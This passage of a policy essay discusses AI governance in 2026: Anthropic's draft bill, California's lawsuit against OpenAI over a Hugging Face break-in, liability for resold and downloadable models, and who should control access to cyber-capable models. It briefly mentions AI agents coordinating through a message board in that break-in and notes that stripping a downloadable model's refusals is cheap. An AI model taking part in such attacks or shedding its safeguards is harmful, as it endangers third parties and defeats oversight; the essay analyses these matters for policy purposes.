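Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In June, the company had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today.

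### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its safety promises were deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Those profits could far exceed the fines under SB 53.

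*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account supports this argument, because its staff noticed the agents' message board in May and received an alert in June. OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and points to the technical reports and new safeguards it has produced since. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". If several companies were responsible for those incidents, the number supports both Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable and OpenAI's claim that it has been singled out.

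The suit would not directly settle who is liable when an approved customer misuses GPT-6 Cyber. To decide that, a court would first have to determine whether OpenAI should be held responsible for a criminal's deliberate act. OpenAI's vetting records would probably be important evidence, which would give providers a reason to check customers carefully. The deception claim could have a less useful effect, by encouraging companies to publish fewer safety promises for courts to examine. OpenAI may also have replaced every model in the case by the time a judge rules.

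### Two hard cases

Many laws are based on the assumption that one company makes a model, sells it and knows who uses it. This assumption is false for a coding tool that resells another company's model, and for a model that anyone can download.

| Legal option | Coding tool that resells a model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-misuse law | Applies to the customer who attacks, but police may need both companies' records | Applies to the attacker, but no provider has records |
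| Export controls | On Commerce's older view, hosted access is not an export; on its June view, someone must check each user's nationality | US rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain freely |
| EU AI Act | The main duties stay with the model's developer | The systemic-risk duties still apply, but a recall cannot reach existing copies |
| California's SB 53 | Applies to the model's developer, not the tool's maker | Applies to large developers within the state's reach |
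| Approval before release | The regulator must decide whether approval covers resale with weaker safeguards | The last chance to act, and only against developers who obey |
| Lawsuits | Each company can blame the other | The victim may be unable to identify the model, and its developer may be abroad |
| Government testing | Results may not apply to the tool's own settings | Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards |

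The order to Anthropic shows how difficult resale can be. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. When a tool sends all its users' requests through one account, even the tool's maker may know only their email addresses. A law could require the maker to pass on a verified identity for each user of a permissive model, similar to the checks Anthropic already does when it verifies such tools' users itself. This modest change would close much of the gap in identifying users.

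No rule fully prevents the misuse of downloadable models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A licensing law could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but not a company in a country that allows it. Criminal law still applies to whoever carries out an attack, but the best protection is to repair software before such a model appears.

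### Who should grant access

Companies currently make most of these decisions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that their access programmes help determine which security firms can compete.

The practical argument for letting companies decide who gets access is that they can act quickly. A provider can close an account within hours and correct a bad rule the same week. An agency would need to vet thousands of applicants while models changed every month or two. It might also reject unusual but excellent researchers because their work did not fit a form.

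Companies also earn money from each customer they approve, while much of the harm from a bad approval falls on strangers. They don't share all their information, so a person OpenAI bans for an attack might apply to Anthropic the next day. A public body could hear appeals, apply each ban across all companies and require reasons for refusals. It could also require companies to disclose evidence that outsiders cannot get now, such as how often approved users misuse a model. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

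That demand applies to governments too, as the private order to Anthropic shows. A government might also favour companies it likes. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, which gives it a particular conflict of interest, because it may want some flaws to stay unfixed. Under the voluntary framework, the government can have a model for a month before ordinary defenders do.

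Dividing the power between companies and government seems better than giving all of it to either. Companies could keep choosing individual customers, under public rules that set minimum checks and let rejected applicants appeal. The power to stop a release affects far more people and is harder to leave with the seller. It should belong to a public body that publishes its standards, explains its decisions and has to defend them in court. That body should not be the agency that collects vulnerabilities for espionage.
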